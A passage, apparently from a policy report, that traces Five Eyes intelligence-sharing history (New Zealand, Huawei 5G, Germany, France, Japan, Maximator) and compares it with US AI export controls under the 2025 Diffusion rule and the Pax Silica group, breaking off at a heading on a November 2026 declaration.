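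An ally with hosted access to an AI model would have none of this protection, since closing its account would not disrupt the others. It would be harder to drop if American developers relied on its data centres, or if its staff worked in joint teams that the United States wanted to keep. But even New Zealand's protection was limited, since, according to Neems, the GCSB acknowledged that its own stations could not handle the collection work if it lost all American help.

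### The Waihopai station

Lange's government gave the GCSB more money, which allowed it to hire more staff. In 1987 the government also decided to build a station at Waihopai, in the South Island, to intercept satellite communications. Filer says the decision was partly a response to the dispute and aimed to make New Zealand less dependent on other countries' intelligence, though the GCSB had been considering satellite interception since 1979. Waihopai opened in September 1989.

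In Hager's account, the station tied New Zealand more closely to its partners. It intercepted traffic from the Intelsat satellites, which carried international phone calls, faxes and telexes across the Pacific. Its computers searched this traffic for keywords and addresses, using a separate list for each of the five agencies, and automatically sent each partner the messages that matched its list. New Zealand did not know what it was collecting for the others. Hager says nobody told the government about these links when it approved the station. Battersby and Ball also cite Richard Kerbaj's claim that the NSA funded the construction.

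At first, two existing stations gave the partners everything that Waihopai intercepted. In January 1994, the first of a new generation of Intelsat satellites came into service over the Pacific. These satellites had more precise beams, so stations in the northern hemisphere could no longer pick up all the southern traffic. Waihopai and a sister station in Australia became the network's main source for it. The NSA credited New Zealand with "valuable access not otherwise available" in a memo that The Intercept (2015) obtained from Snowden.

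New Zealand thus had more to offer after the dispute than before it, although it was no more independent. The advantage had faded by 2021, when the GCSB announced that it would remove the Waihopai dishes, which were then contributing to less than 0.5% of its intelligence reports. An ally that offers the United States sites or electricity for AI would also have to expect the value of its contribution to change with the technology.

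### Full sharing returns in 2009

The United States had said its measures would last until New Zealand changed its policy, which New Zealand never did. In October 2007 the Americans proposed a new defence relationship. By February 2008 their embassy was uneasy about how long Helen Clark's government was taking to reply, according to cables reported by the NZ Herald.

The United States and New Zealand fully restored their intelligence relationship on 29 August 2009, according to a January 2010 US embassy briefing for Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, reproduced in Scoop's *Wikileaks* (2010). The embassy advised her to mention the restoration in private but not to comment on it to the media, though she had already spoken publicly in October 2009 about resuming intelligence sharing. NBR's *Government silent on leaked cables* (2010) reports that the New Zealand government declined to comment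 when the cable leaked in December 2010.

By then New Zealand special forces were on their fourth deployment to Afghanistan, and the embassy valued the country's experience in the Pacific islands. The nuclear law remained popular and still prevented a formal security alliance with the United States.

New Zealand kept its nuclear ban and regained full intelligence sharing, but only after 24 years. An ally that lost access to frontier AI for even two years would miss several generations of models. Outsiders might also struggle to tell how much access the ally had lost. If Hager is right, Washington let the public believe in 1985 that the cut in sharing was larger than it was, and in 2009 it kept the date of the restoration secret.

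### Huawei and common security practice

In August 2018 Australia advised its telecoms companies not to use 5G suppliers that a foreign government was likely to direct in ways that conflicted with Australian law. The guidance named no companies, but Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE were the obvious targets, and Huawei said the government had told it both were banned. Some countries had hoped to manage the risk by keeping Huawei out of the core of the network, where the most sensitive functions are, and letting it supply the masts and antennas at the edge. Mike Burgess, who led Australia's signals intelligence agency, argued that the distinction between core and edge would disappear in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network would threaten all of it.

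Reuters reported in 2019 that Australian officials had pressed for action on 5G before the United States began its global campaign against Huawei.

In November 2018 New Zealand's GCSB told Spark, a telecoms company, that its plan to use Huawei equipment in its 5G network would create significant national security risks. Ministers insisted that this was not a ban on Huawei, because the law required the GCSB to assess each proposal separately.

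Britain thought it could manage the risk. Since 2010, a centre in Banbury funded by Huawei and overseen by British officials had been examining the company's equipment and software. Its reports were highly critical of Huawei's engineering, but they gave Britain some knowledge of what it was buying. On 28 January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the core of 5G networks and away from sensitive sites, and to limit it to 35% of the rest.

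American officials had warned for a year that such a decision could affect intelligence sharing. In February 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told Fox Business that the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. In January 2020 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to stop intelligence sharing with any country that allowed Huawei in its 5G network. The bill did not become law.

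British officials said they did not believe the threat. Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the Financial Times that he had no reason to think the relationship would suffer. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, told Parliament GCHQ had confirmed that the design of the public phone network had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified material.

Raab had a point, because the shared security rules that came with UKUSA protect intelligence and the systems that carry it, and classified reports do not travel over ordinary mobile networks. The Americans were in effect asking for a common standard for commercial infrastructure too. Their best argument was that an attacker inside a phone network could track officials or shut down services the armed forces depend on, without reading any secret reports. Pompeo visited London two days after the British decision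 and said that American information should pass only through trusted networks, but that the Five Eyes relationship would remain strong.

### Why Britain changed its mind

On 14 July 2020 Britain reversed its decision. It told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove all of it from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated that this and the earlier restrictions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

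The clearest change was in Huawei's supply of chips. On 15 May the United States had restricted the use of American technology to design or make chips for Huawei, including by foreign manufacturers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, reviewed the consequences and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Years of inspecting Huawei's existing equipment in Banbury would be of little help in assessing the redesigned products.

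The sequence suggests that the sanctions mattered more than the threat to intelligence sharing. Britain approved Huawei after a year of American warnings about sharing, and there was no public sign of a cut afterwards. It then reversed course within two months of the chip rule. But other pressures were also growing. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled against the government over Huawei. Relations with China were worsening because of the pandemic and Beijing's new security law for Hong Kong. The intelligence threat also remained, since the Daily Telegraph reported in May that the White House was reviewing whether to keep some spy planes and intelligence staff in Britain. The technical finding may have given ministers a respectable reason to do what many of their own MPs already wanted.

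If the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Britain, it would have lost Britain's contribution in return. Restricting Huawei's access to chips cost American suppliers some sales, but it did not require Britain's consent or affect the intelligence relationship. The restrictions made Huawei's future products harder to trust, which removed the option Britain had chosen. An ally that builds its AI on foreign chips is vulnerable to the same kind of restriction, even if it is in good standing in the Five Eyes.

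Canada did not announce a ban on Huawei and ZTE until May 2022. In December 2018 it had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. China then detained two Canadians and held them until September 2021, which made any decision on Huawei riskier. By the time Canada announced the ban, its big operators had already chosen European suppliers for most of their 5G equipment. The United States does not appear to have withheld intelligence from Canada over the delay, which is another reason to doubt Pompeo's warning.

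### Cut-offs over unrelated quarrels

A member can also lose access to intelligence for reasons unrelated to security. In August 1973 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, briefly stopped supplying Britain with some American intelligence. He was angry that Edward Heath's government was coordinating its response to his "Year of Europe" diplomatic initiative with the rest of the European Community instead of dealing with Washington first. Britain had not leaked anything or broken a rule on handling intelligence.

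In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Trump, had suggested expelling Canada from the Five Eyes to pressure it. Trump was then threatening Canada with tariffs and saying it should become an American state. Navarro denied the report, and Canada remained a member. Expelling Canada would have been difficult because the United States could end its own arrangements with Canada but not Canada's separate ties with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It could only try to keep American material from reaching Canada through those ties, as the NSA reportedly did with New Zealand.

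An AI agreement would be vulnerable to the same kind of quarrel. Clear rules on data centres and staff vetting would help an ally show that it had complied, but would not stop an American president from using access as leverage in a trade dispute. The ally would be safer if the agreement listed the permitted reasons for withdrawing access and required advance notice, neither of which UKUSA does.

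### When a junior member withholds

In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain has several territories there and had helped the United States find such boats so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and detain the crews. That September, the US military began destroying the boats and killing the people on board. According to CNN, British officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Canada had reportedly also told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence for targeting.

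Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false, and the British government would not comment on intelligence matters. If CNN was right, Britain restricted one kind of intelligence while the rest of the exchange continued, much as the United States had done with New Zealand. The 1955 text of UKUSA would have required American agreement to the restriction if any of the material came from intercepted communications. No public evidence suggests that Britain asked for it.

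The strikes continued, so the pause gave Britain little leverage. The United States had its own aircraft, ships and satellites in the area, just as it had other navies to work with in 1985. Britain could withhold intelligence from operations it considered unlawful, but only because it knew how the Americans were using it. A country that hosted data centres for American AI would find it harder to set such a condition unless its agreement with the United States let it find out what the computers were running.

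## Allies outside the five: Germany, France and Japan

Germany, France and Japan all have larger economies than Canada, Australia or New Zealand, but none belongs to the Five Eyes. Under the UKUSA agreement, they are third parties. The NSA had around 30 such partners in 2013, according to Der Spiegel's *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe*.

A third party negotiates with the NSA over particular subjects, and neither side has a general duty to share what it collects. The partner typically gets equipment, training and some reports in return for access that the NSA could not easily get alone. The Intercept (2014) described one such exchange, RAMPART-A, in which partner countries secretly let the NSA install equipment on fibre-optic cables crossing their territory. Each side agreed not to use the equipment against the other's citizens, but there were exceptions, according to an NSA document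 that did not list them.

Third parties also have less protection from American spying. In an internal presentation that Der Spiegel obtained, the NSA wrote that it could spy on the communications of most of these partners and often did. Even Britain had only an understanding with exceptions, and Germany had no such understanding. The NSA could eavesdrop on a country's ministers while that country was helping it tap a cable.

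### Nine Eyes, Fourteen Eyes and SIGINT Seniors

The NSA also leads two larger groups of agencies. The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018) describes them using the Snowden documents. SIGINT Seniors Europe began in 1982 with nine members and focused on the Soviet military. After the attacks of September 2001, it grew to 14 members and shifted its focus to counterterrorism. The NSA set up a Pacific counterpart in 2005.

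| Label | Members | Status of the label |
|---|---|---|
| SIGINT Seniors Europe | The Five Eyes, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden | Official name |
| Fourteen Eyes | The same countries | NSA shorthand |
| Nine Eyes | The Five Eyes, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Used inside the agencies, but journalists made it sound like a general tier |
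| SIGINT Seniors Pacific | The Five Eyes, South Korea, Singapore and Thailand, later also France and India | Official name |
| Sixth Eye | Usually Japan | Used by politicians and journalists |

The Nine Eyes seems to have started as a group for sharing intelligence about Afghanistan. By January 2013 the Afghan group had the same 14 members as SIGINT Seniors Europe, so the smaller group probably did not last. In November 2013 the Guardian quoted GCHQ minutes that described the Germans as "a little grumpy" about not being invited to join the Nine Eyes.

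Both SIGINT Seniors groups share intelligence by topic. The Pacific network, CRUSHED ICE, carried intelligence about counterterrorism, and in 2007 the NSA was only starting to suggest other subjects. India leaked some of the top-secret material the NSA gave it after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. The NSA then gave India less of that material but kept the relationship. An American government could share AI in the same way, by letting a country use a restricted cyber model to protect its power grid without promising it anything else.

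In 2013 the NSA wanted a permanent site where the European members would work together. It preferred Britain because a site there would be easiest to run for the Five Eyes' benefit. The Intercept reports "persistent pushback" from some of the other members.

### Germany and the no-spy agreement

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been "eager" for closer ties with the NSA since 1962, according to NSA documents reported by DW. The NSA counted it as a success that the German government had reinterpreted a privacy law so that the BND could share protected information with foreign partners more easily.

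Much of the cooperation took place at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, a listening station that the NSA handed over to the BND in 2004. The NSA supplied search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The BND ran them against the traffic it intercepted and passed on the matches.

In October 2013 Der Spiegel's reporters found evidence that the NSA had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel called President Obama, and the White House said that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so in future, but did not mention the past. The NSA appears to have kept her in a database with more than 100 other foreign leaders, according to The Intercept (2014). The NSA also targeted the German foreign ministry, for which WikiLeaks' *NSA Helped CIA Outmanoeuvre Europe on Torture* (2015) listed 20 targets.

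Germany had been asking for a no-spy agreement since the first Snowden revelations in the summer of 2013. That August, six weeks before a federal election, Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that the Americans had offered one. Emails that German media published in 2015 showed that the White House had made no such commitment.

Talks between Germany and the United States on a no-spy agreement had failed by the spring of 2014. According to the New York Times, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the Germans that the United States had no such agreement with any ally, and that others would soon demand one if Germany got it. Obama had already said publicly that no country had a no-spy agreement with the United States, and the published UKUSA text supports his statement. Germany was asking for a firmer promise than the Five Eyes had given one another, but it lacked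 the decades of integration that made their looser understanding work.

Merkel got a narrower commitment in January 2014, when Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. The promise did not cover ministers, officials or companies, and a later president could withdraw it.

German anger had some practical effects. In June 2014 the government said it would let a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon expire, partly because of the surveillance. In July it told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave, after the arrest of a BND employee who had been selling documents to the Americans. Federal prosecutors investigated the tapping of Merkel's phone but not the wider surveillance of Germans, and dropped the case in 2015 for lack of evidence. According to Der Spiegel's *New NSA Revelations*, the NSA never sent Germany the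 package of relevant documents it had promised.

The intelligence relationship changed much less. The Intercept (2014) reported that in June the BND and the NSA were still close, and that the United States was building a $124 million intelligence centre in Germany. In 2015 a parliamentary inquiry learned that the NSA's search terms at Bad Aibling had included European governments and companies. The BND then stopped passing on internet traffic from the station, but resumed within a year. By then German media had reported that the BND also spied on allied governments, which weakened Merkel's complaint that friends should not spy on one another.

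The Verizon decision may be the better guide to how an ally would react to unequal treatment over AI. The BND had no partner that could replace the NSA, while the German government could easily buy phone and internet services from another company.

### France's attempt at a closer arrangement

France had tried to negotiate similar protection a few years before Germany, and seems to have got further. According to French press accounts, NSA director Keith Alexander suggested in 2009 that France join the Five Eyes. President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted the same status as the existing members, including a promise that France and the United States would not spy on each other. Dennis Blair, then the US director of national intelligence, supported an agreement, but the CIA opposed it and Obama did not approve it.

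In June 2015 WikiLeaks published a March 2010 NSA report on a conversation between France's ambassador in Washington and Sarkozy's diplomatic adviser, which the NSA had apparently learned about by spying on France. The two officials expected Sarkozy to complain to Obama that the United States was backing away from the deal, and they thought the main obstacle was that the United States wanted to keep spying on France.

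These accounts differ on how much the United States had offered France. A bilateral agreement would not have made France a party to the arrangements with Britain and the others, so "sixth eye" may exaggerate the offer. Either way, the negotiators could agree on more sharing but not on the limits to espionage that France wanted in return.

The two countries worked together anyway. They had been discussing closer signals intelligence cooperation since 2006, and the Snowden documents revealed an arrangement called Lustre under which France exchanged data with the Five Eyes. France had valuable data to trade because undersea cables from Africa and the Middle East come ashore on its coast. When Le Monde reported in October 2013 that the NSA had collected data on 70 million French phone calls in a month, Alexander told Congress that European agencies had supplied the data described in such reports.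 Le Monde then reported that France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, had been sending the NSA large amounts of data.

After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the United States told its military to share operational plans and intelligence with France more freely. Five months earlier, WikiLeaks had revealed that the NSA spied on three French presidents. France gained more from the shared emergency than from its earlier request for equal status, at least on matters related to the emergency.

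### Japan as a possible sixth eye

Japan's main problem has been other countries' doubts that it can keep secrets. It has also been wary of joining, and in 2007 it refused to enter SIGINT Seniors Pacific because, according to the NSA, "unintended disclosure of its participation would be too high a risk".

By 2020 Japan's defence minister, Taro Kono, was saying that the country was "eager" to work more closely with the Five Eyes, according to the American Security Project's *The Sixth Eye*. That December a group of American Asia specialists led by Richard Armitage and Joseph Nye recommended moving towards a "Six Eyes" network. In 2021 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for a report on adding Japan, South Korea, India and Germany, but none of these steps led to an invitation.

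Japan can offer some useful signals intelligence. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, a Japanese station recorded the pilot, and the United States played the recording at the UN Security Council. American Security Project calls Japan's capabilities sophisticated. But *Why Japan wants to create its first modern spy agency*, a July 2026 Washington Post article by Lee, Tanaka and Miller, reports that Japan has no known comprehensive effort to intercept communications or recruit human sources. A former senior Western intelligence official told the Post that Japan was "years away" from contributing valuable intelligence on the hardest targets, such as China and North Korea.

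*Japan's 2026 Intelligence Reform* (Kobayashi, 2026) says that Japanese leaders relied so heavily on American strategic intelligence for decades that they saw less need to develop their own. Memories of wartime repression also made the public suspicious of strong intelligence agencies. Japan therefore had less to offer when it later wanted a closer relationship. An ally that relied on American AI for as long could also end up with less to offer, even if it had never formally promised not to build its own.

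Objections about Japan's ability to keep secrets also have a long history. In 2000 a Japanese naval officer passed documents to a Russian military attaché. In 2006 and 2007 investigators discovered that a junior officer had copied details of Aegis, the American naval air-defence system, onto a disc and given it to colleagues, who made more copies. The United States temporarily stopped sending parts for a Japanese destroyer's radar upgrade while Japan was trying to buy the F-22 stealth fighter.

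Hughes and Ogi (2026) trace the reforms that followed. In 2007 Japan and the United States agreed to give each other's classified military information "substantially equivalent" protection, which let Japan meet the standard without copying American law. A 2013 secrecy act made background checks a legal requirement for people handling the most sensitive information and set prison terms of up to ten years for leaks. Similar rules for economic security information followed in 2024, and a 2025 cyber defence law allowed the government to disrupt attackers' systems.

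Hughes and Ogi think Japan's critics underrate these standards. They point out that Japanese companies assemble F-35 fighters, whose technology the United States guards closely, and that nobody has reported a leak of classified F-35 information from Japan. But a leak could have gone unnoticed. Ken Kotani, an intelligence expert at Nihon University, told Lee and colleagues that in most cases Japan cannot tell that spies have stolen something. In 2022 Blair, by then long out of office, reportedly called Japan's cyber security the biggest weak point of its alliance with the United States.

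On 27 May 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law creating a National Intelligence Council, chaired by the prime minister, and a bureau to coordinate the country's rival agencies. The bureau opened on 31 July, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch new intelligence bureau on July 31* (2026). *Japan Moves to Centralize Intelligence amid Mounting Strategic Challenges* notes that the Five Eyes members have reportedly offered support. Japan's wish to join them is only one motive for the reform. RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* (2026) also describes it as an effort to become more self-reliant and depend less on the United States.

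The harder reforms are still to come. In November 2026 a government panel was still discussing legislation against foreign interference, although American Security Project writes as though stricter anti-espionage laws already existed. Japan's first national intelligence strategy is due by spring 2027, according to Takahata's *A National Intelligence Strategy for Japan* (2026). The government is also considering a foreign intelligence service. An anti-spy bill failed in the 1980s. Critics objected to its broad definition of state secrets and its use of the death penalty, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Japanese Espionage Law Would Need to Respect Rights* (2025). Japan's parliament still has no committee dedicated to overseeing intelligence.

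Japanese membership remains "far from guaranteed", according to American Security Project. The five have never published conditions for new members, so Japan cannot know which reform would be enough. Meanwhile, it has built narrower arrangements. Australia said in 2024 that it would send staff to a joint US–Japanese analysis cell near Tokyo. Japan's agreements with Canada and New Zealand on protecting classified information took effect in early 2026. *Entry into force of the Japan-New Zealand Agreement* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that Japan now has such an agreement with each of the five.

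### Maximator, a second club of five

Some of the excluded European countries formed their own signals intelligence alliance in the 1970s. The public learned of it only when Bart Jacobs, a Dutch professor of computer security, described it in *Maximator* (2020). He relied on three independent sources in Dutch intelligence for its existence and membership, and on individual sources for many of the details. A few months later, a German newspaper published a BND employee's handwritten note about two European alliances. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) examines that note.

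Denmark started the alliance in 1976 with Sweden and Germany. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. They named it after the Bavarian beer their representatives were drinking while trying to think of a name. Satellite interception was becoming important and needed expensive equipment, so the members wanted to divide the work and exchange methods. Jacobs does not mention resentment of the Five Eyes as a motive.

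The members exchanged intercepted messages, still encrypted, and discussed interception as a group but codebreaking only in pairs. A member might tell another how a cipher machine's algorithm worked, but normally left the other to work out how to break the cipher. Doing its own decryption protected each country against invented messages from a partner, but also required it to keep its own codebreakers.

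The Maximator alliance gave its members more independence from the NSA, but some of its success depended on its best source, a joint operation between the BND and the CIA. From 1970 to 1993 the two agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Many customers got deliberately weakened versions. The BND told its Maximator partners how the algorithms worked, but according to German records, the countries it informed did not learn who owned the company.

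It also helped the Five Eyes during the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina used Crypto AG machines, and GCHQ could not decrypt their messages when the war began. A Dutch specialist travelled to Britain and explained how the machines worked, according to a source directly involved. The United States knew the same secret, so it is odd that Britain needed to ask the Dutch. Jacobs suggests that the United States may have hesitated to take sides in the first weeks, or that Britain asked both and the Dutch answered first. According to a German account, however, the Americans supplied the solution.

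At another point, the NSA had to buy a Dutch decryption device. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, sold a weakened cipher machine, but no one could read its messages at a useful speed without a special chip that Philips had also designed. A third party with a rare skill could therefore supply the inner circle, at least for one problem.

Despite their exclusion from the Five Eyes, these countries continued to cooperate with the NSA while building their own alliance, and all five of its members belonged to SIGINT Seniors Europe by 2013. They could do this because each already had capable codebreakers and a mid-sized state could afford the equipment. A group of allies that wanted its own frontier AI model would have to spend much more, and most would have less experience to share.

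Allies in lower tiers could also receive a weakened frontier model without knowing it. Cipher machines offer a precedent. When Turkey, a NATO member, wanted new ones for its internal communications, the United States wanted to sell it a weakened version, but Germany objected. The Americans then went through the Dutch authority responsible for secure communications, which asked Philips to make the weakened machine and kept the secret even from the Dutch codebreakers for several years.

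Maximator was selective too. It turned down countries that asked to join, allegedly including Norway, Spain and Italy, because the members thought the applicants lacked the necessary skills. Norway had stopped trying to break diplomatic codes in 1965. Belgium received no invitation because it had too little capability in either interception or secure communications. It bought weakened Crypto AG machines, and both the Five Eyes and Maximator could read the messages it sent on them.

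## The 2025 AI Diffusion rule and Pax Silica

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a list sorting countries by their access to AI, whereas the tiers in the UKUSA system were secret for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply.

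### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on how much the bureau trusted the destination.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau said these governments had taken steps to stop chips from being diverted, and that their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company headquartered in one of these countries could import chips to any of them without a licence if it certified that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing to train a frontier model. A UKUSA member accepts much the same condition when it agrees not to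 show intelligence to a third party without its partner's consent.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau left its restrictions on them unchanged.

Everyone else, well over 100 countries, fell in between. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited their chip imports in units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, then the usual chip for training large models, is rated at 15,832 units. An exception for small orders let one customer import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national allocation of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

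Trusted companies could exceed the allocation in two ways, both of which required them to meet strict security standards:

- A company based in the top group could become a "universal" validated end user and build data centres across the middle group. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the top group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
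- A company based in the middle group could become a "national" validated end user. By the end of 2027 it could then have the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in the country it was approved for.

The Biden White House also offered to double the allocation of any government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

### The same data centre in three countries

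Suppose three local companies each want to build a data centre with 20,000 H100s, which comes to about 317 million units.

The Australian company signs the certificate and orders the chips. It needs no licence, and Australia has no allocation to use up.

Under the small-order limit of 1,700 chips a year, the Polish company would need about 12 years to buy 20,000, so it has to apply for a licence. Its data centre uses 40% of Poland's allocation for the three years, which leaves room for a second project of the same size but not a third. The company could avoid drawing on the allocation by becoming a national validated end user, if it met the bureau's security requirements.

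The Chinese company would almost certainly be refused a licence at any size.

An American cloud company with universal status and at least 286,000 such chips worldwide could build the same data centre in Poland without using any of the country's allocation. One with a million chips could put 70,000 in Poland, more than the country's entire allocation. The rule therefore mainly limited computing in Poland that American or other top-group companies did not own.

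### The first controls on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 calculations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models trained with less computing than the best open-weight model. The bureau's main worry was theft, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

Companies based in the top group could receive controlled weights without a licence. This is the closest the United States has come to a published list of allies that may hold a copy of a frontier model. But the exemption only removed a legal obstacle, and developers could still refuse to share their weights.

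Hosted access was open to nearly everyone, and the bureau placed no new restrictions on using models through apps and programming interfaces. It wrote that controlling where the weights and large clusters were located would let people around the world keep using the most advanced models this way. In 2025 Washington treated hosted access as the safe kind to offer, but a year later it briefly suspended foreigners' hosted access to two models.

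### Wider than the Five Eyes

All four of America's Five Eyes partners were in the top group, but they had no privileges there that Ireland or Taiwan lacked. Japan, which has hoped for years to join the Five Eyes, ranked equally with Britain.

The list looks more like the Fourteen Eyes than the Five Eyes. It included all 13 of the NSA's partners in SIGINT Seniors Europe, plus Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The overlap is probably because rich countries with long-standing American ties tend to appear on both lists, not because the bureau copied an intelligence list.

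The rule split America's other alliances between the top and middle groups. The top group left out 17 of the 27 members of the European Union and 19 of the 32 members of NATO, including Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal, Greece and Turkey. Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states were also in the middle group.

### Objections to the tiers

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its member states should be able to buy American chips without limits. The EU is a single market, so a rule that treated Germany and Poland differently was also awkward in practice. Two of the first seven sites the EU had chosen for its "AI factories" were in Greece and Luxembourg, which were both in the middle group.

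Poland based its complaint on its loyalty as an ally. It spends a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member and hosts American troops. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would try to get the decision changed. Israeli officials also wanted their country moved up, and could point out that Nvidia develops much of its networking equipment there. Switzerland, which has some of Europe's best AI researchers, was unhappy as well.

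American companies objected to the rule on commercial grounds. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that countries in the second tier would doubt whether they could rely on American supplies and would turn to China. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Both companies stood to lose sales, but Smith's point about reliability applied even to countries that wanted far fewer chips than the limit allowed, because a government planning a decade of investment would care about the limit long before reaching it.

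The rule's defenders replied that the limits were generous. According to the Biden White House, most chip orders were small enough to need no licence, especially those from universities and hospitals. Few countries in the middle group were close to 50,000 H100s in early 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security also cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no restrictions. It argued that there was some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country. A worldwide licence requirement would let it track where chips went, and the prospect of validated status would give companies a reason to improve their security.

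The defenders had a good case on chip quantities but a weaker one on rank. The bureau had given two general criteria for the top group, but no score that Poland could compare with Spain's and no procedure for countries to apply to join. Poland therefore had reason to resent the rule even if it could buy every chip it wanted.

### Withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

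The Commerce Department gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new regulations, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. So resentment of the tiers became part of the official case for abolishing them before they had restricted any shipments.

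President Trump was in the Gulf that week promoting large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the rule would have hindered, so resentment was probably not the deciding factor. His administration preferred to bargain with each country separately. This spared it from ranking its allies in public, but countries could no longer look up where they stood.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign markets, and the government provides financing and diplomatic support for those it selects. A package may well include a frontier model, but the buyer gets it as a customer, on whatever terms the companies offer.

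### Who belongs to Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, the group covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth (Hudson Institute, 2026).

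The members appear to have been chosen for what they can contribute. Japan supplies materials and machines for making chips, South Korea makes memory chips, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and money to invest. Israel and Singapore, which the Diffusion rule had placed in the middle group, were founding members.

Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. On 25 June the European Commission signed for the whole EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). This gave the 17 member states that the Diffusion rule had left out at least a collective place. Greece, one of the 17, had already signed individually, as had Finland and Sweden.

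Sources disagree on how many members Pax Silica has. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten new members that week, while Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and ITIF counts 25 signatories in August. Much of the disagreement may come from how each source treats the EU and Taiwan, which are not ordinary member states. A figure of 35 is the number of signatories to a separate statement on AI policy, which commits them to favour growth over strict regulation.

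Canada is not a member. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says it had guest status at the launch, and Bean notes that critics have faulted the group for leaving it out. Canada has minerals, cheap electricity and excellent AI researchers, so its trade dispute with the Trump administration seems a more likely reason for its absence than a lack of things to contribute. A founding partner in signals intelligence can evidently be left out when the United States organises its allies around AI.

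### What members undertake

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories say they want to share practices on investment security, build trusted data centres and cables, reduce excessive dependencies and respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology from outside control.

The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding, the European Commission confirmed after consulting the State Department, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. France and several other member states had asked how the group would be governed and whether it might restrict the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands favoured joining, partly so that the EU could deal with Washington as a bloc.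 France was the harshest critic, describing Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. These objections to the terms of membership came a year after Europeans had complained about being left out of America's inner circle.

### The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026

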